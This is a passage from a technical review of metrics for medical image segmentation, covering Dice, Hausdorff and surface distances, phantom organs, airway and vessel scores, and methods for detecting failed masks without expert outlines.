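The false-negative and false-positive volumes are often more useful than the ratios because a reader can compare them directly with the volumes that matter in an operation. For leakage, it helps to split the false-positive volume by the organ it came from, which requires a reference outline of each organ. If a liver mask includes 90 ml of the right kidney, the liver's precision is still 95%, but about half of the kidney is labelled as liver.

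The Dice score also penalizes a mask slightly less for being too large than for being too small. A mask that misses 40 ml of the 200 ml kidney scores 0.889, and one that adds 40 ml scores 0.909. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), a catalogue of such problems by 62 experts, notes that this difference may matter in radiotherapy.

### The distance between two surfaces

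A liver mask that is 1.2 mm too thick all round includes about 90 ml of other tissue, as much as the mask that leaks into the kidney, and has the same Dice score of 0.98. (This and the following examples treat each organ as a ball. Real organs have more surface for their volume, so the numbers are approximate.) The two masks differ in how far the error extends from the true surface, which the 95% Hausdorff distance measures:

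$$\mathrm{HD95} = \max\big(d_{95}(A,B),\; d_{95}(B,A)\big)$$

Here *d*<sub>95</sub>(*A*,*B*) is the 95th percentile of the distances from the mask's surface to the reference surface, and *d*<sub>95</sub>(*B*,*A*) is the same measurement in the other direction. The thick mask has an HD95 of 1.2 mm. If the 90 ml leak bulges out of the liver as a hemisphere, the HD95 is about 18 mm.

HD95 leaves out the worst 5% of each surface so that a single stray voxel in the reference outline does not ruin the score, but it can also leave out a real leak. If a liver mask is exact except for a finger of false tissue 2 cm wide and 4 cm long running along a vessel, the finger makes up under 4% of the mask's surface and HD95 is 0 mm. The ordinary Hausdorff distance, which uses the largest distance instead of the 95th percentile, is 40 mm. On a 200 ml kidney, the same finger makes up about 15% of the surface,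 and HD95 is about 30 mm. An evaluator looking for leaks from a large organ should therefore also report the ordinary Hausdorff distance and check the scans where the two differ widely, though some of those differences will come from stray voxels.

Surface Dice, also called normalized surface distance, measures what share of the two surfaces lies close enough together:

$$\text{surface Dice} = \frac{|\partial A_{\tau}| + |\partial B_{\tau}|}{|\partial A| + |\partial B|}$$

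∂*A* and ∂*B* are the two surfaces, and the subscript τ marks the parts that lie within a tolerance τ of the other surface. The tolerance is usually 1 to 3 mm in medical imaging, to allow for differences that would also occur between two careful experts.

Surface Dice can depend heavily on the tolerance. A 160 ml mask of the 200 ml kidney could be 2.6 mm too thin all round, or exact except for a missing lower end. With a tolerance of 2 mm, the thin mask has a surface Dice of 0 and the mask without the lower end has 0.77. With a tolerance of 3 mm, the scores are 1 and 0.79. HD95 is 2.6 mm for the thin mask and 17 mm for the other. The tolerance is best fixed before the test, based on how much experts disagree on the same organ. Surface Dice does not measure how far an error exceeds the tolerance, so a surface that is 4 mm off lowers the score as much as one that is 40 mm off.

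The ordinary Dice score depends on the size of the organ, whereas surface Dice does not. A mask that is 1 mm too thin all round scores 0.98 for a liver, 0.96 for a kidney and 0.85 for a 5 ml gland. *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient* (2025) compared scores for men and women after adding or removing a uniform margin around reference masks. Differences in organ size also affect comparisons of Dice scores between organs, or between adults and children.

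Distance scores also depend on the software that calculates them. *MeshMetrics* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2025) reports that 11 open-source tools used five different methods to find the surface of a mask and did not agree on the formulas. For the same pair of masks, the tools differed by over 100 mm in Hausdorff distance and by over 30 percentage points in surface Dice. One cause is that most tools treat the surface as a set of points and take the 95th percentile of the distances at those points, although the points are not evenly spread over the surface. Another is that distances on a voxel grid can take only certain values, so surface Dice changes in jumps when the tolerance is about the size of a voxel. The paper's own software converts each mask into a mesh of small triangles and weights each distance by the triangle's area. Evaluators should report the name and version of the tool they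 use, and HD95 values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same tool.

HD95 also has to be calculated in three dimensions, because a slice-by-slice calculation can miss that a mask ends too early, as it did with Temple and Rowbottom's parotid mask.

### Lost slices and loose pieces

If a mask includes no false tissue, its Dice score depends only on the missed fraction *f*:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2(1-f)}{2-f}$$

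A mask that misses 30% of an organ can still have a Dice score of 0.82, whether it is a little thin everywhere or lacks whole slices. Wang (2026), in *Whole-Slice Misses Escape Round-Trip Filtering and Volumetric Dice*, measured how often whole slices are missing from the masks of a network that was adapted from MRI to CT and processes one slice at a time. In 36 of 120 patients, the network missed at least 30% of the spleen. Of the missing tissue, 72% lay on slices where the mask covered less than a tenth of the spleen, which Wang calls lost slices. A quarter of the spleen slices had a Dice score below 0.1, but fewer than 2% scored between 0.1 and 0.5.

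When Wang trained the network further on its own predictions, the mean Dice score over four organs rose by 0.009, even though the number of lost spleen slices rose from 773 to 941. The study covers one type of network and mainly one organ, and a three-dimensional network may lose slices far less often. Still, lost slices are easy to count once a reference outline exists.

Counting the connected pieces in a mask finds other errors. Each kidney, like the liver and the spleen, is normally a single piece, so a kidney mask in three pieces is either fragmented or includes specks elsewhere. The count treats a speck of two voxels the same as half a kidney, so it should either exclude pieces below a minimum size or be reported with the volume of the largest piece. It also depends on how the program defines connection. Many programs treat two voxels as connected if they touch at a corner, and a stricter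 rule that requires a shared face can give more pieces.

The number of connected pieces stays at one when a mask ends too early or leaks, because leakage by definition remains attached to the organ. In Wang's patients, about 55% of the lost slices lay beyond the ends of the predicted spleen, so losing them did not split the mask. The count is more informative for vessels. *Same Branches, Different Trees* (2026) points out that two masks of the coronary arteries can recover the same branches but join them into different numbers of pieces.

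### Organs that are absent

Most of these scores fail, as the Dice score does, when the patient lacks the organ. The missed fraction and the volume error divide by zero, and there is no reference surface to measure distance from. Only the false-positive volume is defined for every patient.

Suppose a test includes ten patients. Seven have the organ, and the network outlines it with a Dice score of 0.80 in each. Surgeons have removed it in the other three, and the network draws it anyway in two of them. The mean Dice score depends on what the evaluator does with the three:

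| Rule for absent organs | Calculation | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5.6 / 7 | 0.80 |
| 1 for an empty mask, 0 for a phantom organ | (5.6 + 1) / 10 | 0.66 |
| 0 for a phantom organ, leave out empty masks | 5.6 / 9 | 0.62 |

Under the first rule, the two phantom organs have no effect on the score. Under the second, which Rickmann and colleagues used, they count, but the mean becomes hard to interpret, because a network that never drew a phantom organ and outlined the seven real ones with a Dice score of only 0.51 would also have a mean of 0.66. Wang recommends the third rule, which at least gives no credit for empty masks.

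The second rule can raise the score a lot without any change in the outlines of real organs. Rickmann and colleagues tested an nnU-Net design on 11 outlined scans, six of them from people without a gallbladder, and its mean Dice score for the gallbladder was 0.67. When they used the patients' surgical records to delete every phantom gallbladder, the mean rose to 0.82. The networks had drawn a phantom in an average of 27% of the six scans, or about 1.6 scans. That is 0.15 of the 11, which accounts for the whole gain, and the outlines of the five real gallbladders did not change.

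It is clearer to report the mean Dice score over only the patients who have the organ, here 0.80, and to give the hallucination rate separately. That rate is the share of patients without the organ in whom the network draws it, here 2 of 3, or 67%. (Luo and colleagues report ratios of this kind for RAOS.) Three patients are far too few for a reliable rate, since the 95% interval runs from 9% to 99%, but reporting the rate separately shows this uncertainty, which a single mean would hide. The number of real organs that the network missed entirely belongs beside the hallucination rate. Here it is 0 of 7, which by the formula in the previous section is still compatible with a miss rate as high as 35%.

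The hallucination rate depends on what counts as drawing a structure. Rickmann and colleagues count even a single voxel, which is strict and simple, but a voxel in a typical CT scan is only about 0.002 ml. A hallucinated structure of 0.01 ml is a nuisance, while one of 150 ml will end up in a dose calculation. Studies could sensibly also report the rate with a minimum size, such as 1 ml, or list the volumes of the hallucinated structures.

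### Airways and vessels

Most of the volume of an airway tree lies in the windpipe and the large bronchi, so a mask can lose many small branches with little effect on its Dice score. The same is true of blood vessels. *Seen but Not Connected* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested this on reference outlines of the coronary arteries. Cutting the last 10 mm off every branch removed 43% of the length near the ends of the tree but lowered the Dice score by only 4 points out of 100. Drawing every vessel one voxel thicker lowered it by 41 points.

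Airway competitions therefore score algorithms on how much of the airway tree's length they find. The first large one, EXACT'09, compared 15 algorithms on 20 chest CT scans in 2009. Nobody had outlined the scans completely. *Multi-site, Multi-domain Airway Tree Modeling (ATM'22)* (2023) reports that the organisers cut the algorithms' own masks into branches, had trained observers accept or reject each branch, and merged the accepted ones into the reference. A branch that all 15 algorithms missed was therefore not in the reference and did not lower any algorithm's score. Even so, *Extraction of airways from CT (EXACT'09)* (2012) reports that no algorithm found more than 74% of the reference's total length on average.

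An algorithm could score well on length alone by labelling much of the lung as airway, so EXACT'09 also measured leaks by number, volume and false-positive rate. These measures do not always agree. *Optimizing parameters of an open-source airway segmentation algorithm using different CT images* lists one algorithm's results for each test scan. In one scan it had 23 leaks totalling 246 mm³ and a false-positive rate of 1.8%. In another it had only two leaks, with nearly the same total volume, but it found a much smaller airway tree, so the rate was 7.5%. In a third scan it had no leaks but found only 37% of the tree's length.

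The second competition, ATM'22, had 500 scans. Three radiologists corrected outlines that networks had drawn, which took 60 to 90 minutes per scan. Its two main scores for completeness are

$$\text{tree length detected} = \frac{T_{det}}{T_{ref}} \qquad \text{branches detected} = \frac{B_{det}}{B_{ref}}$$

where *T* is the length of the centrelines, the lines running down the middle of each branch, and *B* is the number of branches. The competition added the Dice score and precision, which fall when a mask leaks.

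Metrics with the same name can have different definitions. In ATM'22, a branch counts as detected if more than 80% of its centreline is correct, according to *Airway Segmentation Network for Enhanced Tubular Feature Extraction* (2025). In EXACT'09, more than 1 mm was enough, according to *A Precise Pulmonary Airway Tree Segmentation Method*. Definitions of "leakage" also vary. The 2025 paper defines it as the false-positive volume divided by the reference volume, but its printed formula is 1 minus that ratio, so readers have to work out whether a high value is good or bad. *Automatic airway segmentation from computed tomography* measures centreline leakage, the length of predicted centreline outside the reference as a share of the reference length. A round blob of false tissue has a large volume and a short centreline, so the two definitions can rank the same masks differently.

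New methods often find more branches but also leak more. *Boundary-Emphasized Weight Maps for Distal Airway Segmentation* (2025) compared a new loss function with an established one on the ATM'22 data. The network trained with the new loss found 5.5% more of the airway length and 7.7% more of the branches, but did slightly worse on precision and leakage. It is not clear from these numbers alone that it was better at recognising airways, because lowering the threshold of the network trained with the established loss might have had a similar effect.

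One way to compare methods is to plot the length each one finds against its false-positive rate, as *Segmentation of distal airways using structural analysis* did for the EXACT'09 entries. A method is better only if it finds more length at the same false-positive rate. Chen and Wang applied this idea to vessels. Their reaching rate measures how much of the last 20 mm of each reference branch the mask connects to the root of the tree along the true vessel, so a stretch reached through a leak does not count. They compare masks at the same off-reference volume, which is the false-positive volume divided by the reference volume.

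Chen and Wang trained nnU-Nets for the coronary and the pulmonary arteries, with Dice scores of 0.89 and 0.88, but the reaching rates were only 77% and 80%. Their own method for drawing the mask from the network's probabilities raised the rates to 91% and 96%. The best single threshold for each patient, at the same off-reference volume, reached only 79% and 83%, so a better threshold explains little of the gain. Chen and Wang designed both the score and the method that does well on it, although they say that they fixed the score first. The score also shares a weakness with all these measures. Experts often stop outlining before the vessel ends in the image, so a correct branch beyond that point counts as a leak. Readers who did not know the source of the additions judged nearly all of them to be vessels.

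### Choosing the scores

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), developed by a consortium of 73 experts, is the most widely known guide to choosing scores. Evaluators first describe the task by stating whether the boundary or the volume matters most, how small the structure is, how reliable the reference outlines are, and whether the structure can be absent. They then use the answers to select a set of scores.

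Start with an overlap score, either Dice or intersection over union (the overlap divided by the combined volume of the two masks). The two convert into each other, so reporting both adds nothing. An exception applies to structures that are always tiny and have unreliable outlines. If one kind of error is worse than the other, use the F-beta score, which weights them:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

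*P* is the precision and *R* is 1 minus the missed fraction. With β = 1 this is the Dice score. Setting β = 2 weights missed tissue more heavily and separates the kidney masks that tied on Dice. The 160 ml mask scores 0.83, the 250 ml mask 0.95 and the displaced one 0.89. For tubes such as airways, the guide recommends the centreline Dice score, which compares the centreline of each mask with the volume of the other.

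The next step is to add a score for the boundary, and one for the volume if the volume matters. Surface Dice is the default boundary score where experts disagree about the exact edge, as they usually do. Scores should be calculated for each patient before averaging, and reported with confidence intervals. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, the companion paper, notes that one popular software library instead pools the voxels of all patients by default. If ten patients each have a 200 ml kidney, and a network outlines it perfectly in nine and misses it completely in the tenth, the mean Dice over patients is 0.90 and the pooled Dice is 0.95.

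When a task involves finding objects as well as outlining them, the guide by Maier-Hein and colleagues also recommends one score for how many of the objects the network found and another for how well it outlined those. For example, if a liver contains tumours of 30 ml, 1 ml and 1 ml, and the mask covers exactly the largest, the Dice score is 0.97 even though the network missed two of the three tumours.

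Maier-Hein and colleagues planned regular updates, but no revised version seems to have appeared by December 2026. The main thing that later work adds is a warning about the software. Podobnik and Vrtovec compared the consortium's own program with their mesh calculation on 80 pairs of breast tumour masks, and the HD95 values differed by up to 85 mm. The recommendations are also general, and altered anatomy is not their subject. Combining them with the failures in this field gives a short list:

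| Purpose of the mask | Scores to report besides Dice |
|---|---|
| Volume of an organ before surgery | Signed volume error; false-positive volume in each neighbouring organ |
| Dose in radiotherapy | Surface Dice; missed fraction; difference in the reported dose |
| Patients who may have lost the organ | Hallucination rate; share of real organs missed |
| Airways and vessels | Tree length found at a fixed leakage; number of pieces |
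| Finding tumours | Number of tumours missed; missed fraction of those found |

For each of these scores, the worst cases are worth reporting along with the mean. None of the scores measures whether the network gives a warning when it is wrong. Researchers use other tools for that, such as risk-coverage curves.

### Scores, dose and editing time

A geometric score is a proxy for an effect on patients or staff, and it can predict that effect poorly. The clearest example from altered anatomy is a study of flaps, living tissue that surgeons move from elsewhere in the body to fill the gap left by a tumour. Thariat, Mesbah and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Segmentation via deep-learning approaches for the assessment of flap volume*, trained nnU-Net to outline flaps on CT scans of 148 patients with head and neck cancer. The mean Dice score in cross-validation was 0.69, about the same as the 0.70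 between experts in an earlier study. The network did worse on the most unusual anatomy, such as where surgeons had removed bone without replacing it, and where metal had caused severe streaks.

Thariat and colleagues then laid the network's outline and the expert's over the dose map from each patient's radiotherapy plan and compared the mean dose inside each outline. The median difference was 0.02 Gy and the mean was −0.68 Gy, which they call not clinically significant overall. But the differences ranged from −28.8 to 4.5 Gy, and the outlines' Dice scores ranged from 0 to 0.93. If these figures come from the 28 patients set aside for testing, which seems likely, the one patient with the −28.8 Gy error accounts for the whole negative mean, and the differences for the other 27 averaged about +0.4 Gy.

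The small median probably reflects the treatment more than the accuracy of the masks. In half of the patients, at least 83% of the flap lay inside the region prescribed 66 Gy. Where the dose is nearly uniform, a displaced outline gives almost the same mean dose as a correct one. The team plans to use the network in a trial that aims the radiation at the join between the flap and the surrounding tissue rather than at the whole flap. The dose would then change steeply across the flap, and the same outline errors could matter much more.

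Other studies calculated the correlation between scores and doses. *Geometrically focused training and evaluation of organs‐at‐risk segmentation via deep learning* looked at the bladder, rectum and bowel in women treated for gynaecological cancer. It compared six scores with the error in the dose to the most heavily irradiated 2 cm³ of each organ. The correlation was weak for Dice (−0.15), HD95 (0.22) and surface Dice (−0.20), but stronger for a weighted Dice score that the paper introduces (−0.54). Dice and the Hausdorff distance had stronger correlations in *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy*, at 0.63 and 0.46 respectively with the change in how tightly the dose fitted the treatment target.

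The two results are compatible. How tightly the dose fits a target depends on the target's entire outline, so overlap is a fair guide to it. The 2 cm³ of the bladder that receives the highest dose is a small patch next to the tumour, and most of the bladder's surface doesn't affect it. A 5 ml error on the far side lowers the Dice score as much as one on the near side, but may not change the dose to that patch. For organs like the bladder, recalculating the dose is better than estimating it from a geometric score.

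Editing time is the other practical measure, and on average correcting an automatic mask is much faster than drawing one by hand. In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, outlining the organs around a head and neck tumour took a median of 55 minutes by hand, while checking and correcting the software's masks took 17. The software also needed about 10 minutes to process and import each scan. In *Implementation and clinical evaluation of an in-house thoracic auto-segmentation model*, the median total time for the chest fell from 1,509 to 750 seconds. Nearly all of the saving came from the lungs, each of which took about half a minute to correct and over six minutes to draw. The oesophagus took 161 seconds to correct and 146 to draw, a difference that could be due to chance.

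It is unclear which score best predicts editing time. *Deep Learning for Automated Ventricle and Periventricular Space Segmentation* states, citing earlier work, that Dice and HD95 have little relation to it. The paper favours surface Dice and added path length, which is the length of outline the editor has to redraw. The chest study measured all four scores, and for most organs they correlated at most weakly with correction time. The exceptions were the aorta, oesophagus and left lung.

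Part of the reason may be that editing time depends on the editor. In *CT-based auto-segmentation of multiple target volumes for all-in-one radiotherapy*, two oncologists corrected automatic masks for the same ten patients with rectal cancer. One took an average of 164 seconds per patient and the other 671, although both needed about half an hour or a little less to outline a patient by hand. The slower one may have been more careful, or the faster one more experienced. Either way, a time measured with one editor may be off by a factor of four for another.

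## Detecting failures when no expert outline exists

Every score in the previous section compares a mask with a reference outline, but hospitals use segmentation software to avoid drawing one. Failure detection tries to find bad masks without using a reference outline. It gives each mask a confidence score, which should be low when the mask is bad. The software accepts masks that score at or above a threshold and sends the rest to a person for review. A silent failure is a bad mask that scores high enough to be accepted, so it enters the volume or dose calculation without review.

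To detect failures, a confidence score only has to rank the masks in order of quality. Suppose three masks with Dice scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 get confidence scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. A confidence threshold of 0.5 separates the bad mask from the good ones, even though each confidence score is at least 0.25 below the mask's Dice score.

Detecting failures also differs from detecting unfamiliar scans. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* that every scan from a new hospital is unfamiliar to a network, but only some of the masks will be wrong, and a familiar scan can also produce a bad mask.

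### Uncertainty at each voxel

The cheapest confidence score uses the probabilities that the network already calculates. Entropy measures how evenly these are spread over the classes at one voxel:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

A voxel with probabilities of 0.67 for liver, 0.24 for kidney and 0.09 for background has an entropy of 0.83, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11. High entropy usually marks blurred borders and ambiguous tissue, but it does not mark confident errors, which training with the Dice loss makes more likely.

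Several predictions for the same scan give more information than one. Sikha, Riera-Marín and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling*, compared the usual ways of producing them. An ensemble uses separately trained networks. Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, and leaving it on afterwards makes each run give a slightly different result. Test-time augmentation alters the scan, for example by rotating it, then reverses each change in the resulting mask before comparing the masks.

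Mutual information separates disagreement between networks from doubt they share. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one network gives a voxel a probability of 1 for liver and another gives it 0, the average is 0.5, and the entropy of that average and the mutual information are both 0.69. If both networks give 0.5, the entropy is still 0.69 but the mutual information is 0. Disagreement suggests that the training scans were not enough to determine how to label such tissue, while shared doubt suggests that the scan itself does not show whether the voxel is liver.

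### From many voxels to one number

The simplest way to turn millions of voxel uncertainty values into one score is to average them over the scan, but that average rises with organ size. Even a good mask has uncertain voxels along its border, and a larger organ has more border. Treat the liver as a ball, as before, and suppose that only the voxels in a 2 mm band along its surface are uncertain. A normal liver of 1,860 ml then has about 146 ml of uncertain voxels, and a liver twice that size has about 232 ml. The extra 86 ml is almost three times the volume of a 30 ml gallbladder. In two scans of equal size, a perfect mask of the enlarged liver would therefore get a worse score than a mask of a normal liver and a gallbladder that is uncertain throughout.

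Averaging uncertainty only over the organ's own voxels has the opposite effect, making small organs look uncertain even when their masks are good. This happens because the 2 mm band makes up 31% of the gallbladder's volume but only 8% of the normal liver's.

Zenk and colleagues tried several remedies. One leaves out a band four voxels wide along the border and averages the confidence of the remaining voxels. Another averages confidence within blocks ten voxels on each side and uses the lowest average as the score for the whole scan. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, worked best. It was trained to predict the Dice score from five numbers: the mean confidence inside the mask, outside it and along its border, the size of the mask, and the number of connected pieces.

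### Agreement among several networks

Pairwise Dice skips the voxel probabilities and compares finished masks. With *M* networks that produce the masks *A*₁ to *A*<sub>M</sub>, the confidence score is the average Dice score over all pairs:

$$\kappa = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Dice}(A_i, A_j)$$

Five networks form ten pairs. If four of them draw the same mask and the fifth draws one with a Dice score of 0.6 against it, six pairs score 1 and four score 0.6, so the confidence score, which is the mean, is 0.84. Uncertainty about the border of a large organ has little effect on this score, because moving the border by a voxel hardly changes the overlap. nnU-Net's cross-validation already produces five networks, so the main extra computation is running them all on each scan. Users of a closed commercial product usually cannot do this, but they can compare its masks with those of a second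 product.

This score should catch scans on which the masks are unstable, for example because a new scanner or an unexpected device has changed the image. If two of the five networks draw a gallbladder and the other three draw none, six of the ten pairs score 0, and the low average shows the disagreement. But if all five networks miss a kidney that is present, every pair gives 0 divided by 0, and the score is undefined. Hémon and colleagues tested both entropy and disagreement among five networks as warnings for organs with a Dice score below 0.7, and they counted organs that the network had missed completely as undetectable. A program designed to segment both kidneys should therefore flag an empty mask directly, without relying on the score.

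When a patient has two scans, a network can be checked by comparing its masks on both. Hémon and colleagues aligned each patient's planning CT with a cone-beam CT taken at the treatment machine and found an average Dice score of 0.88 between the two masks of each organ. They warn that this score measures consistency rather than correctness, because it stays high when the network makes the same error on both scans, and imperfect alignment lowers it even when both masks are right.

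### A network trained to predict the Dice score

A second network can learn to estimate the Dice score from a scan and its mask. Its training requires many masks with known errors, and a good segmentation network produces too few. In *QCResUNet*, Qiu, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) created such masks for brain tumours on MRI. They trained two segmentation networks, nnU-Net and nnFormer, seven times each on different combinations of the four MRI sequences, and saved masks from early in training, when the networks were still poor. They also rotated, shifted, scaled and bent the experts' outlines. This gave about 98,000 training masks from 667 patients. They sampled these masks evenly from ten levels of quality so that the second network would train on as many bad masks as good ones.

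QCResUNet predicts the Dice score, the surface Dice and a voxel-level map of segmentation errors. The table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted Dice score. The voxel uncertainty method uses dropout and a random forest, and the plain network (ResNet-50) predicts the scores without an error map.

| Test masks | Reverse classification accuracy | Voxel uncertainty | Plain network | QCResUNet |
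|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, same collection as training | 0.315 | 0.144 | 0.070 | 0.064 |
| Brain tumours, sub-Saharan Africa | 0.302 | 0.165 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Brain tumours, a hospital in St. Louis | 0.308 | 0.187 | 0.103 | 0.087 |
| Heart chambers and muscle | 0.291 | 0.085 | 0.061 | 0.057 |

The plain network gave most of the improvement over the older methods, so the large set of flawed masks probably mattered more than the new design. The more distinctive result is the error map. Its Dice score against the true map of errors was 0.77 on the training collection and about 0.70 and 0.68 on the two outside collections, compared with 0.36, 0.31 and 0.28 for a map of uncertain voxels. The error map was less accurate for masks that were already good, where the only errors were thin strips along the border.

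Qiu and colleagues also balanced the test masks for quality, which makes the task easier than it would be in clinical use. With an average error of 0.06, the method can distinguish a mask that scores 0.9 from one that scores 0.4, but not 0.90 from 0.85, and most masks in a hospital may lie in that upper range. The method works with masks from any software, including closed products, but it needs all four MRI sequences. The main collection contains only scans from before surgery.

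*Quality Control for Medical Image Segmentation Under Domain Shift With Heteroscedastic Regression* (Lennartz and Schultz, 2026) describes a model that predicts both a mask's Dice score and the uncertainty of that prediction. Suppose two masks each have a predicted score of 0.90, one with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the other with 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, the first has almost no chance of falling below 0.80 and the second has a chance of about 25%. A hospital can therefore set one threshold for the predicted score and another for its uncertainty. Lennartz and Schultz report that the method filtered out bad masks more reliably than score agreement and kept substantially more good ones than entropy or anomaly detection. Their abstract does not quantify these gains.

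The right threshold can also differ between scans. If two experts' outlines of a faint lesion agree with a Dice score of only 0.7, a mask that scores 0.7 may be as good as an expert's, but the same score on a healthy liver would mean a serious error. In *Difficulty Estimation for Image-Specific Medical Image Segmentation Quality Control*, Fournel, Bartoli and colleagues (2026) predicted how well experts would agree on each scan and used the prediction as that scan's threshold. On COVID-19 lung lesions outlined by several experts, the mean error of the prediction was 5.6 percentage points of Dice. In a simulated clinic, using these thresholds instead of a single one for all scans doubled the precision of the quality check. The method should suit operated patients, in whom experts may disagree more, but it needs training scans that several experts have outlined.

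Some published results for quality prediction are internally inconsistent. For liver masks, Sikha and colleagues report that their best model explains 0.85 of the variation in Dice scores (R²) and that its predictions have a correlation of 0.65 with the true scores. R² cannot exceed the square of the correlation, which is 0.42 here, so at least one of the two figures is wrong or refers to different data. Their results for skin lesions, an R² of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.97, are consistent.

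### Reverse classification accuracy

To test a predicted mask, reverse classification accuracy trains a small segmentation program on only the new scan and that mask, then applies the program to reference scans that experts have outlined. The best Dice score on any reference scan becomes the estimate of the new mask's accuracy. The method uses the best score rather than the average because a good mask only has to transfer well to one similar patient. A common variant replaces training with registration, which deforms the new scan to match a reference scan and carries the mask along.

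The method therefore depends on having a similar patient among the reference scans. Qiu and colleagues attribute its poor results on brain tumours to this, since tumours vary so much in location, size and shape. Altered anatomy could make the score too low or too high. A correct mask of the small remnant left after liver surgery may match none of the reference livers and get a low score. A mask of a missing kidney, drawn in the usual position, may overlap a reference patient's real kidney and get a high score.

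### Distance from the training data

Another group of methods describes each case by a list of numbers, called features, and measures how far the list lies from those of the training cases. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d^2 = (e-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (e-\mu)$$

Here *e* is the list of features for the new case, μ is the average over the reference cases, and Σ is their covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, *d* also accounts for unusual combinations of features. For example, a long liver may be ordinary if its volume is large but unusual if its volume is small.

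The choice of features determines which failures the distance can find. Features from inside the segmentation network mostly capture how unusual the image is. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, instead measured the shape of the mask, including its roundness, flatness and largest diameter. In a second version, they coloured the mask onto the scan and passed the picture through DINOv3, a general image network that they did not retrain. Both versions need only the scan and the mask, not access to the segmentation software.

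A shape distance should catch masks that are ragged, fragmented or swollen by a leak. It may also give a low score to a correct mask of an organ that surgery has reshaped, and it would not be expected to flag a normally shaped mask of an organ that isn't there. The same applies to the variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild correct masks, which flags any mask it rebuilds badly.

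*MID* (2026) measures the distance between a set of scans with their masks and a reference set. A hospital can use this distance to detect that its recent masks have got worse as a group, but not to identify the bad ones.

### Volume, position and number of parts

The simplest checks need only the mask and some knowledge of anatomy. A program can flag a kidney mask of 20 ml, a liver in three pieces, a spleen on the patient's right, or two organs that overlap. Comparing organs with each other catches more errors. The 90 ml leak described in the first section raises the liver volume by only 5%, but it leaves the right kidney mask with half its normal volume, so comparing the two kidneys would reveal it.

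Scans of patients who have had surgery will set off many of these alarms even when the masks are correct, which is tolerable if a reviewer would want to see those scans anyway. The most direct check for organ hallucination is to compare the list of segmented organs with the patient's surgical record.

The table sets out what to expect from each method, given how it works.

| Method | What it needs | Failures it should catch | Failures it can miss |
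|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel uncertainty | The network's probabilities | Blurred borders, ambiguous tissue | Confident errors |
| Pairwise Dice | Masks from several networks | Unstable masks on unusual images | Errors that all the networks make |
| Network that predicts Dice | Many flawed masks for training | Errors like those in its training | New kinds of error |
| Reverse classification accuracy | Outlined reference scans | Badly placed masks of normal organs | Phantom organs in the usual place |
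| Distance of the mask's shape | Reference masks | Ragged, swollen or broken masks | Phantom organs of normal shape |
| Volume, position and parts | Normal ranges | Swapped sides, lost halves, fragments | Errors that leave these values normal |

### Risk and coverage

Risk-coverage analysis measures how well a confidence score protects the user. Each mask has a risk, usually 1 minus its Dice score, which the evaluator calculates from reference outlines that the detector never uses. The evaluator ranks the scans from most to least confident and accepts them one at a time. Coverage is the share accepted so far, and selective risk is the average risk among them. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage:

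$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n}{n}, \qquad R_k = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k}{k}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the risk of the scan in position *i*, and *R*ₖ is the selective risk after *k* scans. Lower values are better. Zenk and colleagues illustrate the idea with four scans whose risks are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72:

| Order of acceptance | Selective risk after 1, 2, 3 and 4 scans | AURC |
|---|---|---|
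| 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.72 (perfect) | 0.100, 0.300, 0.433, 0.505 | 0.335 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.7, 0.72 (first two swapped) | 0.500, 0.300, 0.433, 0.505 | 0.435 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.72, 0.7 (last two swapped) | 0.100, 0.300, 0.440, 0.505 | 0.336 |

Rank correlation, a common alternative to the AURC, is 0.8 for both swaps, even though the first puts a bad mask ahead of a good one and the second exchanges two masks that are almost equally bad. Only the AURC reflects this difference.

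The formula gives most weight to the scans with the highest confidence, because the first scan counts towards every average and the last towards only one. In a test of 100 scans, the first contributes 5.2% of its risk to the AURC and the last 0.01%. A silent failure at the top of the ranking therefore raises the AURC much more than one at the bottom, as it should. However, a hospital uses only one threshold. If it can review only a tenth of its scans, the selective risk at 90% coverage is more useful than the AURC.

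The AURC also falls when the segmentation improves, even if the ranking does not. Zenk and colleagues see this as an advantage because a hospital cares about the quality of the accepted masks, whatever its source. *U-SEG* (2026) found that a method's side effects on segmentation accuracy can explain much of its result in failure detection. To compare confidence scores alone, an evaluator has to apply them to the same masks. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) notes that a reviewer cannot tell from a ranking how many errors remain among the accepted scans. Methods with statistical guarantees are meant to address this.

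### The comparison by Zenk and colleagues

Zenk and colleagues applied the main methods to six collections. Five of them include test scans that differ from the training scans:

- single MRI slices of brain tumours, with artificial distortions
- full brain MRI, with more low-grade tumours than in training
- heart MRI from other scanner manufacturers
- prostate MRI from other institutions
- CT of COVID-19 lung lesions from other institutions

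The sixth collection, CT of kidney tumours, has no deliberate shift but contains enough difficult cases to produce failures. For each collection they trained 25 U-Nets, using five random starting points for each of five training splits.

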